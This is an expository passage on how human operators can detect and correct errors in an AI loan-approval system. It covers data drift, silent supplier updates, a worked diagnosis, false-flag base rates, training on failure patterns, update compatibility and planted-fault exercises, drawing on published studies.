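Changes in equipment and forms are worth recording even when the decisions still look normal. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends an impact assessment whenever a laboratory changes its scanner, tissue staining, software or workflow. For the lender, equivalent changes would be a new application form or a new supplier of bank data.

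Changes in working habits can also alter what an input means. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of an algorithm that learns to associate a doctor's order for a lactate test with likely sepsis. If the hospital starts testing more patients as a matter of policy, the order no longer means the same thing, even though every value in the record is correct. The Alan Turing Institute's *Deployment Phase Activity Booklet* (2025), written with the UK Ministry of Justice, counts such shifts in meaning as a form of model drift.

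Suppliers do not always announce their updates. *Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects behaviour users can see but is not publicly disclosed. A new safety filter or a new rule for routing requests can qualify even if the model stays the same. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that in March 2023, developers using GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface found that it followed instructions differently and wrote code in a different style. No monitoring alert had fired, and the change came to light through posts on a developer forum about a week after it began.

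Late or missing data were the best early sign of worsening calibration in Kopanitsa's four systems. Calibration is how well predicted risks match the frequency of actual outcomes. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low. In a system that predicted which patients would deteriorate, the slope fell from 1.01 at validation to 0.71 after the first six months of use, while the AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.78. Across the four systems, a rise of one standard deviation in missing inputs was associated with a fall of 0.21 to 0.42 standard deviations in the slope. The figure for changes in patient demographics was at most 0.06, too small to distinguish from chance. These are correlations from one health care organisation, but an operator can see a blank field on the day it appears, while outcomes took up to eight weeks to arrive.

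The size of a change in the input data is a poor guide to how much it will harm a model's performance. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that losing a whole group of data columns might have little effect on a model, while a short delay in one other input could degrade it substantially. The loan officer should therefore report the blank fields without guessing how much they matter.

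Complaints come late and don't reveal loans that the system wrongly approved. Applicants may complain when they are wrongly refused, but they don't complain about receiving a loan.

The table gives the likely causes of each sign, and the harmless explanation that the operator should rule out first.

| Sign | Likely causes | Innocent explanation to rule out first |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible value | Changed unit or format, swapped fields | One applicant's typing error |
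| Broken hard rule | Changed setting, check that no longer runs | Document that arrived after the file was printed |
| Reason that does not fit the file | Wrong input value, another person's data | Inexact explanation of a sound decision |
| High confidence on an unfamiliar input | Case outside the tested conditions | Case that is rare locally but common in the training data |
| Run of the same outcome | Missing input, stuck data feed | Chance, or similar files sorted together |
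| One category treated differently | Fault at one data supplier, new model version, drift | Different mix of applicants, new lending policy |
| More overrides | Falling accuracy, new kinds of case | New officers |
| Scores bunching together | Default values, unfamiliar applicants | Advertising that attracted similar people |
| Blank or late data | Failing connection, changed routine | Planned maintenance |
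| New form or sensor | Changed meaning or quality of an input | Change of appearance only |
| Supplier update | Changed model, threshold or filter | Correction that the supplier announced and tested |
| Changed population | Applicants unlike those in the baseline | Seasonal pattern |
| More complaints | Wrong decisions about one group | Publicity, or an easier way to complain |

### Working through a diagnosis

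Suppose the lender's monthly review shows that the system approved 328 of 800 freelancers, or 41 per cent. The baseline is 50 per cent, and with only chance variation a month's figure should fall between 45 and 55 per cent. The team leader has to explain why the system approved 72 fewer freelancers than the baseline would predict.

She begins with the case mix, since a different set of applicants is the most common harmless cause. In a baseline month with 800 freelancers, the system approves 62 per cent of the 500 who have traded for at least two years and 30 per cent of the 300 newer ones. This month, according to the system's records, only 275 had traded that long and 525 were newer. At the usual approval rates, that mix would give about 328 approvals (0.62 × 275 + 0.30 × 525). The change in mix seems to explain the whole fall, so she could stop investigating.

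However, the explanation depends on a field that the system uses, and that field may be wrong. She therefore checks the input fields against the original documents. In 20 files of supposedly new freelancers, she finds nine who have traded for years. One is a copywriter whose tax returns go back to 2018, but the system records that she started four months ago. No validation rule would have caught this, because four months is a possible value.

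Next she checks the version log. The model has not changed since the spring, but a new online application form went live on the twelfth working day of the month. It asks freelancers when their "current work" began, and many of them give the date of their latest contract. This fits the daily figures, which show approvals falling from about 20 of 40 freelancers a day before the change to 12 of 40 afterwards. Neither the daily limits for freelancers nor those for the team would have revealed the fault, because a 30 per cent approval rate is within the range that chance allows for 40 applications, and eight fewer approvals barely change a daily total of 248.

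Dated records of changes to an AI system make it possible to check whether a sudden change in behaviour followed an update. *You've Changed* (2025), a paper on detecting changes in language models, notes that when an application's behaviour changes suddenly, developers know where to look first if the supplier has documented a change to the model. If the log shows nothing, the team leader should still ask the supplier, who may have updated the model without announcing it.

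Finally, she checks for policy changes. The credit committee tightened its rules for freelancers this month, but only for loans above 30,000. Only six applications were that large, so the change can explain at most six of the 72 missing approvals. If she had started by asking colleagues, somebody would have mentioned the committee's decision, and it would have sounded like a full explanation.

The lender can confirm the cause by entering the true dates in a test copy of the system and seeing whether the refusals become approvals. If all four checks had found nothing, the relationship between freelancers' finances and repayment might have changed, and she would have to pass the question to someone with the repayment data.

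### Whether people notice

The team leader had a monthly figure to start from, but experiments on people who have only the cases in front of them are less encouraging. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Some participants could see how the model weighted each feature, while others saw only its prediction.

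In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, the model overpriced apartments with an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and participants who could see the model's workings corrected this mistake less than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result. In the third, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before using the model, and the difference disappeared. The fourth, with 800 people, added a message pointing out the unusual combination. Participants who saw the message strayed further from the model's inflated price, and seeing its workings no longer made a significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the visible workings had overloaded people with information. This suggests that a short note on the screen, such as "income outside the usual range", would serve the lender better than a list of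 model weights.

These participants were lay people using one simple model. A later study, *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), tested people on three tasks with cases unlike the training data. In two of the tasks, people agreed with the AI less often on those cases, as they should have, but in the third they did not.

A system can also deteriorate over time. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. They told the participants that the AI was 96 per cent accurate, but its accuracy fell from 90 per cent in the first ten cases to 60, then 50, then zero. In the last ten cases, the picture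 of the sound did not match the recording.

The participants' own accuracy fell from 81 to 58 per cent. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes. Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer. In the last ten cases this group scored 52 per cent, against 65 per cent for the others, although Schlicker and colleagues had expected the extra step to help. Their first judgements stayed as accurate as before, but they became less confident in them. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that these participants doubted themselves instead of the AI.

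This is hard to reconcile with the third apartment experiment, in which people judged first and transparency did no harm. The results may differ because anyone who looks can see that three bathrooms are odd for one bedroom, whereas a faint heart murmur is open to doubt. If so, judging first should help loan officers more with a contradictory payslip than with a borderline applicant. No experiment has tested this directly. Schlicker and colleagues also always presented the four levels of accuracy in the same order, which may have influenced the results.

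People adapt to a failing system, but slowly. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed a chess experiment in which the quality of the AI's advice dropped from 80 to 20 per cent after 20 of 30 trials. Participants chose good moves 70 per cent of the time before the drop, 21 per cent in the five trials after it, and 33 per cent in the last five. Yet the moves they chose before seeing the advice did not get worse. Only four of the 48 participants Liu could assess individually got back to at least 90 per cent of their earlier level.

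Expertise gives some protection against wrong advice, if different tasks can be compared at all. In two other studies that Liu reanalysed, wrong advice cut the share of correct answers from 51 to 34 per cent among lay people judging art, and from 51 to 44 per cent in a dermatology task whose participants averaged 15 years' experience. In the art study, the people who best resisted wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right.

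Feedback on whether the system was right may matter most. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss difficult reasoning questions with a chatbot that had been consistently right or wrong in earlier conversations. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation later followed the reliable chatbot 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Those who got no feedback followed the reliable one 38 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 48 per cent. A loan officer who waits months to learn who repaid is in the same position as the participants without feedback. She can check the system's facts sooner than its judgement, for example by comparing its income field with a payslip.

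Staff have sometimes noticed real changes in the output of systems in use. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts after nurses reported that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, confirmed that alerts had increased. From three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. This was partly because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. But the number of alerts also rose by 43 per cent while the number of patients fell by 35 per cent, so the loss of healthier patients cannot fully explain the increase. Nobody checked whether the extra alerts were wrong, so it remains unclear whether the model had failed.

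Trella and colleagues describe another trial, of an app that encourages toothbrushing, in which staff noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working correctly, but the surrounding software had not waited long enough to collect everyone's schedule and had sent out blank ones.

Both groups noticed a large change in volume, but slow drift is harder to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* estimates how the performance of a sepsis model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 changed on patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 admissions to intensive care, it missed one more of the 11 patients with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms. A doctor who treats a few of those patients each week could hardly be expected to notice these changes.

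### Why most flags are false alarms

Even an attentive officer will usually be wrong when she flags a file, simply because deviations are rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of the lender's decisions are deviations, that officers catch 80 per cent of them, and that they also flag 5 per cent of normal files. On a day with 400 applications, four are deviations and officers flag 3.2 of these on average. They also flag 19.8 of the 396 normal files. The share of flags that are real is therefore

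3.2 / (3.2 + 19.8) ≈ 0.14

Only about 14 per cent of flags point to a real deviation. Each officer raises one or two flags a day and is right about once a week. If every flag takes ten minutes to resolve, the team spends nearly four hours a day on them and usually finds nothing wrong. Overriding every flagged decision would be worse, since officers would overturn about six sound decisions for each deviation they caught.

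Greater vigilance barely helps. If officers caught every deviation but still flagged 5 per cent of normal files, the share of real flags would rise only to 17 per cent. Cutting the false flags from 5 to 1 per cent of normal files would raise it to 45 per cent. This is why the innocent explanations in the table are worth learning. (Planted faults let an organisation measure both rates for its own operators.)

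Having a second officer check each flagged file also helps. If she is as accurate as the first officer and her mistakes are independent of his or hers, 72 per cent of the flags that both officers raise are real, but the pair catches only 64 per cent of deviations. In practice the gain will be smaller, because two officers who look at the same screen tend to make the same mistakes.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common deviations are in the files officers check. If 10 per cent of the files in a group are deviations, the same officers with the same habits will be correct in 64 per cent of their flags. A new form can make deviations more common, so an odd-looking application submitted through it deserves more suspicion than an equally odd one from the week before the form went live.

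People who oversee AI seem to prefer working this way. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches that focused on borderline answers or the AI's known weaknesses, although the researchers did not measure whether participants caught more errors that way.

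## Teaching the range with examples and known failure patterns

Loan officers can concentrate on a system's weaknesses only if they have learned what those weaknesses are. The one-page range is a start, but officers who have only read it will struggle to apply it to 25 files a day. Training gives them practice in predicting the system's decision on each file, so that they notice when a decision is strange.

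### What the training should contain

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists the minimum topics that training should cover. The list is advisory, and the table applies it to the lender.

| Topic | What the loan officers learn |
|---|---|
| How the system works | Which data it reads, what its scores mean and which applicants it cannot handle |
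| Sample failures | Typical wrong decisions, and how to respond to the common ones |
| Procedures | When to accept, override or refer a decision, and how to record the reason |
| Tools | How to open the original documents, correct a field and take over a decision |
| Aim of the human task | Which errors matter most to the lender and its applicants |
| Criteria where no clear right answer exists | What makes a decision on a borderline applicant sound |

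The aim deserves the most thought, because it determines which errors officers look for. The EDPS contrasts banking, where a false fraud alert annoys a customer, with breast screening, where a missed cancer can be fatal. A loan officer whose manager tells her only to "check the system" will probably look for risky approvals, since bad loans cost her employer money. The EDPS also cites experiments on hiring and lending that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals. Participants were no more inclined to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A lender that wants officers to catch unfair refusals has to tell them so, and should not judge them on bad loans alone.

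Two competent officers can disagree about a borderline applicant, so the lender also needs to give them criteria. For the carpenter with seasonal income, a useful criterion might be whether his average income over the year covers the repayments.

The EDPS suggests asking operators, where time allows, to make their own decision before they see the system's, which makes automation bias easier to detect. But in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, judging first did not protect participants from a failing AI and made them less confident in themselves. The lender could use the method in training and for occasional checks without requiring it on every live file.

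The EDPS also recommends adapting the training to operators' experience. An officer with twenty years in lending may need an hour of training on how data feeds fail, while a new recruit must first learn to read a set of accounts.

### A training session

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a good model for the session. Participants first tried the task alone, then read a "human-AI card", a short summary of the AI's inputs, outputs, training data and accuracy. For an AI that looked for traffic lights in blurred road images, the card gave an overall accuracy of 78 per cent, but only 62 per cent for images with one to four lights.

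Participants then took a series of lessons. In each one, they worked through an example with the AI's answer visible and learned whether they and the AI had been right. Next, they read a description of the wider group the example belonged to, along with the AI's and people's accuracy on that group, advice on whether to rely on the AI, and more examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

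To teach the expected range, the lender can have the officer predict the system's decision before she sees it. A session might use 20 old files. For each, she reads the documents and writes down the decision she expects and how sure she is. The screen then shows what the system decided, whether that was typical, borderline or out of range, and why.

Suppose the first applicant is a librarian on a steady salary who wants to borrow 6,000. The officer expects an approval, the system approves, and the screen labels the decision "typical". The second applicant is a ski instructor who earns well from December to April and almost nothing in summer. The officer again expects an approval, but the system refuses. The screen labels this decision "borderline", because the system approved only about half of similar applicants during the baseline period. The third applicant is a pharmacist whose payslip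 shows 4,100 a month. The system refuses him, and the screen labels the decision "out of range", because the system treated his monthly pay as a year's income, as it did with the nurse. The officer should have reported that file whatever she thought of the applicant.

If the screen only showed officers how well they had predicted the system, they might learn to agree with its mistakes. It should also show what experienced colleagues thought of the decision and, if the lender granted the loan, whether the borrower repaid it. The refusal of the ski instructor's loan application could then be labelled as both normal for this system and probably a mistake.

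One example of each kind is unlikely to be enough. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. The estimate did not change in 67.3 per cent of the 7,200 trials, though Biswas and colleagues could not rule out that some people changed their minds slightly without changing the number. Estimates changed more often when the result was further from what the person had expected. This is a reason for the lender to ask officers how sure they are, and to bring back the kinds of file on which they were confidently wrong.

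### Choosing which failure patterns to teach

A failure pattern is a describable kind of case on which a system errs unusually often. Officers can remember only a few, so the lender has to choose. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for this purpose:

coverage = wrong decisions that fit the pattern / all wrong decisions

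error ratio = wrong decisions that fit the pattern / right decisions that fit the pattern

Coverage measures how much of the problem a pattern explains, and the error ratio measures how well the pattern separates wrong decisions from right ones. In their analysis, Stringham and colleagues treated a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, which means the system is wrong in at least a third of the cases that fit the pattern.

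Suppose a panel of experienced officers reviews 2,000 of the lender's baseline decisions and judges 100 of them wrong. At five minutes a file, the review takes about 170 hours. The panel then proposes four failure patterns.

| Pattern | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any irregular income | 40 | 360 | 40% | 0.11 |
| Seasonal trade | 20 | 30 | 20% | 0.67 |
| Two part-time jobs | 15 | 21 | 15% | 0.71 |
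| Different surnames on two documents | 3 | 1 | 3% | 3.00 |

"Any irregular income" explains the most errors but is too broad to teach, because it applies to a fifth of all files and the system is right on nine out of ten of them. The system got three of the four files with the surname pattern wrong, but an officer would meet such a file only about once a month, so routing those files to a person automatically would be better than teaching the pattern.

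That leaves two patterns, seasonal trades and two part-time jobs. If no file fits both, they account for 35 per cent of the errors but just over 4 per cent of the files. On a normal day, about 17 of the 400 applications fit one of them, roughly one for each officer, and the system gets seven of the 17 wrong. Most decisions are right even within these patterns, so the lesson should teach officers to check such files closely, not to reverse the decision.

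The part-time pattern has only 36 files, so its true error ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.4. The 0.5 cut-off is a convention. Stringham and colleagues recommend setting the cut-off with the people affected, and note that a ratio of 0.33 might justify a warning in medicine. A very accurate system may have no patterns above 0.5, but its rarer failures still matter.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) advises that a description of an AI's behaviour should help people decide whether and how to override the AI, be short and easy to remember, and cover failures that are common or have serious consequences. The advice on simplicity has some experimental support. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports that people more easily learn where an AI fails when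 few features define the failures and the AI fails consistently. The lender's lesson might read: "The system often refuses seasonal workers who apply in their quiet months. Work out their income over the full year before you confirm a refusal."

Teaching operators about a failure can protect applicants until it is fixed. If the cause is a bad data feed, the lender should repair it, but weaknesses in the model itself are harder to remove. Cabrera and colleagues point to interviews in which developers described fixing one problem and finding that the model had started to fail elsewhere, and the examples needed to retrain a model can be expensive or scarce.

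### Whether pattern lessons help

Cabrera and colleagues tested short descriptions of an AI's weaknesses on 225 people, who had to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. One group worked alone and another saw the AI's answers. A third group saw the answers and, whenever a case was one of two types the AI handled poorly, a note about its low accuracy on such cases. The researchers simulated the AI so that it was right on 95 per cent of ordinary cases, but only 40 per cent of cases of one weak type and 20 per cent of the other.

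People with the notes did significantly better on reviews and birds than people working alone, but not on satellite images, where people already scored about 90 per cent without help. Overall, they did not do significantly better than people who saw the AI's answers without notes, so the experiment is weaker evidence for the notes than it first appears.

The notes helped most clearly with two similar kinds of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers repeated mistakes that people working alone avoided, and the notes prevented this. With fake reviews, the notes did not significantly change accuracy on the groups where the AI was weak. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants did not know what to do with the warning. Someone who learns that an AI is unreliable on short reviews still cannot tell which short reviews are fake. A loan officer who knew that the system was weak on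 seasonal workers would have the same problem if they had no idea how to assess those workers themselves.

Mozannar and colleagues taught the patterns in advance, using the lesson format described above. An algorithm found groups of cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group in words. The researchers added these descriptions because participants in their earlier work had to work out the patterns themselves, and only half did so correctly.

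In the traffic-light task, with 50 people in each condition, participants who had taken the lessons were right 82.6 per cent of the time. Those who had read the card but taken no lessons scored 77.2 per cent, slightly below the AI alone (79.0 per cent). Another group, which practised on examples with feedback but never saw descriptions of the patterns, scored 80.4 per cent, which was not a significant improvement. This suggests that the descriptions helped, although that group's examples also came from a different algorithm.

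The lessons made no difference when participants answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from the language model GPT-3.5. They scored 74.4 per cent with the lessons and 75.0 per cent without. Mozannar and colleagues point out that the model was far better at the questions than the participants were, and that its explanations often included signs of uncertainty, so people could already tell when to be careful.

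Stringham and colleagues looked for other reasons for this result. They first checked whether the language model's errors formed patterns worth teaching, and found that they did. In mathematics, for example, every subject in the exam had an error ratio above 0.5.

The method for finding the patterns was more likely the cause. Stringham and colleagues rated how closely automatically generated descriptions matched known patterns, on a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Descriptions from the 2023 study's algorithm averaged between 2.4 and 3.25, depending on the model and the test. Descriptions that score 3 often leave out important details and can mislead learners. A simpler method, which gave GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, scored as high as 4.5, although its results also varied. If the lender uses software to find patterns, its experienced officers should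 check each description against real files before anyone teaches it.

Stringham and colleagues also questioned the earlier study's outcome measure. A person may realise that an AI is likely to get a question wrong and still not know the answer, so their score does not improve. In a new study, they asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 exam questions, taught them the 2023 descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Eighteen people became better at anticipating when the AI would fail. The average gain was 0.88 standard deviations, which is large by convention.

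However, participants saw the same questions twice and the study had no comparison group without lessons, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The participants were all doctoral students in language technology or their friends, whom the researchers recruited after a pilot with online workers produced mostly unusable answers.

The effect also varied by subject. Accuracy in anticipating the AI's failures rose from 13 to 87 per cent for questions on global facts, but fell from 50 to 8 per cent for machine learning and from 64 to 12 per cent for moral scenarios. In the subjects where accuracy fell, participants seem to have applied descriptions to the wrong questions. A loan officer could make the same mistake with a teacher who is paid monthly but takes the summer off. Lessons should therefore include files that resemble a pattern but do not belong to it.

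After training, the lender should measure whether officers recognise doubtful files and whether their final decisions improve. If officers recognise the files but their decisions do not improve, they need better criteria or more help with the lending itself. If they do not recognise the files, the problem is probably in the descriptions.

### General courses on AI

Many organisations teach their staff about AI in general but never mention the failures of a particular system. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that shows the limits of relying on general training. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations.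 For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

Physicians who received the faulty recommendations scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70 per cent of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

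The trial had no group of untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the course was useless or prevented a larger drop. But physicians were still vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of general training. Physicians still have reason to consult AI. In an earlier trial, described in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, AI-trained physicians scored 71.4 per cent with access to a language model and 42.6 per cent without it. The model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who used it.

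Reminders at the moment of decision may add to the benefit of training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 physicians trained in AI who received faulty recommendations in three of six cases. Half saw a general figure for ChatGPT's accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The trial tested the two aids together, so it is unclear which helped.

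Mozannar and colleagues had less success with reminders. They showed people advice to use or ignore the AI whenever an image fitted a known pattern, but those who had both the lessons and this advice scored 79.9 per cent, no better than those who had only the lessons. The traffic light may have worked better because it rated a specific answer, while the advice applied to a whole group of images. A lender could try showing its lesson about seasonal workers beside the relevant files, but should check that this improves decisions before keeping the reminder.

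### Side effects of the lessons

Officers who know two failure patterns may stop looking for other errors and assume that a decision fitting neither pattern is sound. Cabrera and colleagues found that people tended to rely more on the AI for cases without a warning when other cases carried one. This helped in their experiment because the AI was right on 95 per cent of the unmarked cases. At the lender, 65 of the 100 errors lie outside the two taught patterns. The officers should know that figure, and their training files should include some errors that fit no pattern.

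Training can also reduce trust in the system as a whole. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid to use the tool on further diagrams, with a 50-cent prize for each success. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly by whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams, although Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy ones to discourage people more.

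A training session packed with failures could have a similar effect on loan officers. If it made them override an extra 5 per cent of the system's roughly 380 sound decisions a day, they would overturn about 19 more of them, nearly as many as the 20 decisions the system gets wrong. The lender can reduce this risk by telling officers that the training files contain far more errors than a normal day's files, and by ending each session with an ordinary batch in which only about one decision in 20 is wrong.

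### When to retrain

An update to the system can make the lessons false. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has learned to trust an AI's predictions for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98 per cent accurate, up from 95 per cent, but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor may make worse decisions with the new version because she still trusts its predictions for those patients.

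In one experiment, online workers played a game in which they judged whether objects were defective. They could accept an AI's recommendation, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves with no gain or loss. They therefore had to learn when the AI failed, for example on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent. Players did better after the update if it introduced no new kinds of error. If it introduced new ones, they earned less than players whose AI was never updated, because they had to relearn when it failed.

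Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

A compatibility score of 1 means the update has introduced no new errors. Tests on credit-risk data compared models trained on 200 examples with successors trained on 5,000. The successors predicted more accurately but scored only 0.66 and 0.63, depending on the type of model. Most real updates involve a smaller change in training data, so these scores may be unusually low.

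An update with a high compatibility score can still make most of its errors where officers have learned to trust the system. Suppose the provider sends the lender a new version that gets 1,940 of the 2,000 reviewed files right, where the old version got 1,900. The new version still gets 1,862 of those 1,900 right, which gives a compatibility score of 0.98. But 38 of its 60 errors, almost two-thirds, are on files that the old version handled correctly.

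The lender should then recalculate the error ratio of each pattern it teaches. Perhaps the new version is wrong on only four of the 50 seasonal workers, so the ratio has fallen from 0.67 to 0.09 and the lesson now does harm. The new version might also be wrong on 14 of 30 applicants who have just returned from parental leave. That pattern would have an error ratio of 0.88 and account for 23 per cent of the new version's errors. Officers would need to unlearn the seasonal-worker pattern and learn the parental-leave one before the new version goes live.

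The lender's officers are unlikely to notice the change quickly by themselves. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. According to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), the danger is greatest for people who know the old version well and are confident about when to rely on it. The lender's most experienced officers may therefore need retraining the most.

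If the comparison shows that every taught pattern still holds in the new version and no new one has appeared, officers should need only a short notice with the version number and a few examples, not a full course. If a pattern has changed, they need a session with new files. The comparison is worth repeating after a change of threshold, application form or data supplier. The lender can also ask the provider to limit new errors when it retrains the model. Bansal and colleagues did this by penalising errors on cases that the old version had handled correctly, and found that they could often make an update more compatible with the old version without losing much accuracy.

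It is harder to say how often to repeat the training if nothing has changed. Cabrera, Mozannar and Stringham and their colleagues all tested people during or soon after the lessons, so their results don't show how much a loan officer would remember six months later.

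## Practising on planted faults, in training and in service

Loan officers can study the system's failures in files they know are training material, but in daily work nobody tells them which files to doubt. A planted fault is an error that an organisation deliberately puts in its operators' work, without telling them where, to train or test them. In training, planted faults let officers experience a failure before they face a real one. In service, they keep failures frequent enough that officers continue to expect them, and they let the lender measure how many planted faults officers catch.

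### Warnings and first-hand experience

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared people who had only heard that a system could fail with people who had seen it fail. The researchers recruited 24 engineering students to run a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. The simulation normally kept oxygen, pressure, temperature and other readings within their target ranges automatically, but occasionally a valve leaked or a sensor broke. An automated aid then raised an alarm, named the cause and listed the repair steps. The students could check the aid against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but they had to click on each one to see it, and they also had two small side tasks to attend to.

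All the students first spent four hours learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day they practised with the aid, and the researchers warned them all that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the informed group, the aid handled all ten practice faults correctly. For the other half, the experienced group, it raised no alarm for two of the ten. The researchers had the experienced group record every fault and gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit, so that they could not overlook the missed alarms.

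The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid dealt correctly with the first nine, raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth. At the first missed alarm, 80 per cent of the informed group failed to notice the fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, against 18 per cent of the experienced group. At the second, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent. Bahner and colleagues take the gap's disappearance as further evidence that failures themselves change behaviour, since the informed group had also experienced one by then.

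The experienced students had also watched more closely in the two minutes before a fault, while the aid indicated nothing wrong, looking up about 19 readings a minute compared with about 14 in the informed group. But when the aid gave its false diagnosis, 74 per cent of the students followed it, with little difference between the groups. Until then, both groups had checked about 60 per cent of the readings relevant to each diagnosis. Experiencing two missed alarms had taught students to keep watching when the aid gave no alarm, but had not made them more sceptical of its diagnoses.

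The groups were so small that 18 per cent of the experienced group was two people, but the difference at the first missed alarm is still too large to attribute to chance. The similar results for the false diagnosis are weaker evidence, because an experiment this small could easily fail to detect a moderate benefit.

However, an earlier experiment points to the same conclusion. In 2006, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper exposed students to false diagnoses, rather than missed alarms, during training. According to a summary by Bahner and colleagues, these students later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but they did not check the system more often when the aid gave no alarm.

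Operators therefore need to practise spotting failures in each of a system's functions. The lender's system reads figures from documents, refers large applications to a person, recommends a decision and states a reason. An officer who has practised only on wrong refusals may still assume that every application above 40,000 will arrive marked for referral. Her training should include an application above that amount that the system approves without referral, a misread payslip, a bad recommendation based on correct data, and a reason that belongs to another applicant. Two examples of each would make eight faults, which the trainer can scatter among ordinary files over a day or two.

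### One early failure and its effects

A larger experiment tested whether the effect lasts. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 88 engineering students work with a newer version of the same simulation. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave all the students either 5 correct diagnoses over half an hour or 20 over two hours, followed by a false one. Of the 44 students who had experienced the early failure, 2 followed the final false diagnosis, compared with 9 of the other 44. The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference.

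All these students had been warned. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey add in *Misuse of automation*, the first report of the experiment, that the researchers described the aid as highly but not perfectly reliable and told students always to cross-check it. They also admitted only students who had passed a test of finding faults by hand. A lack of skill or information is therefore unlikely to explain why a fifth of the students without the early failure accepted the aid's mistake.

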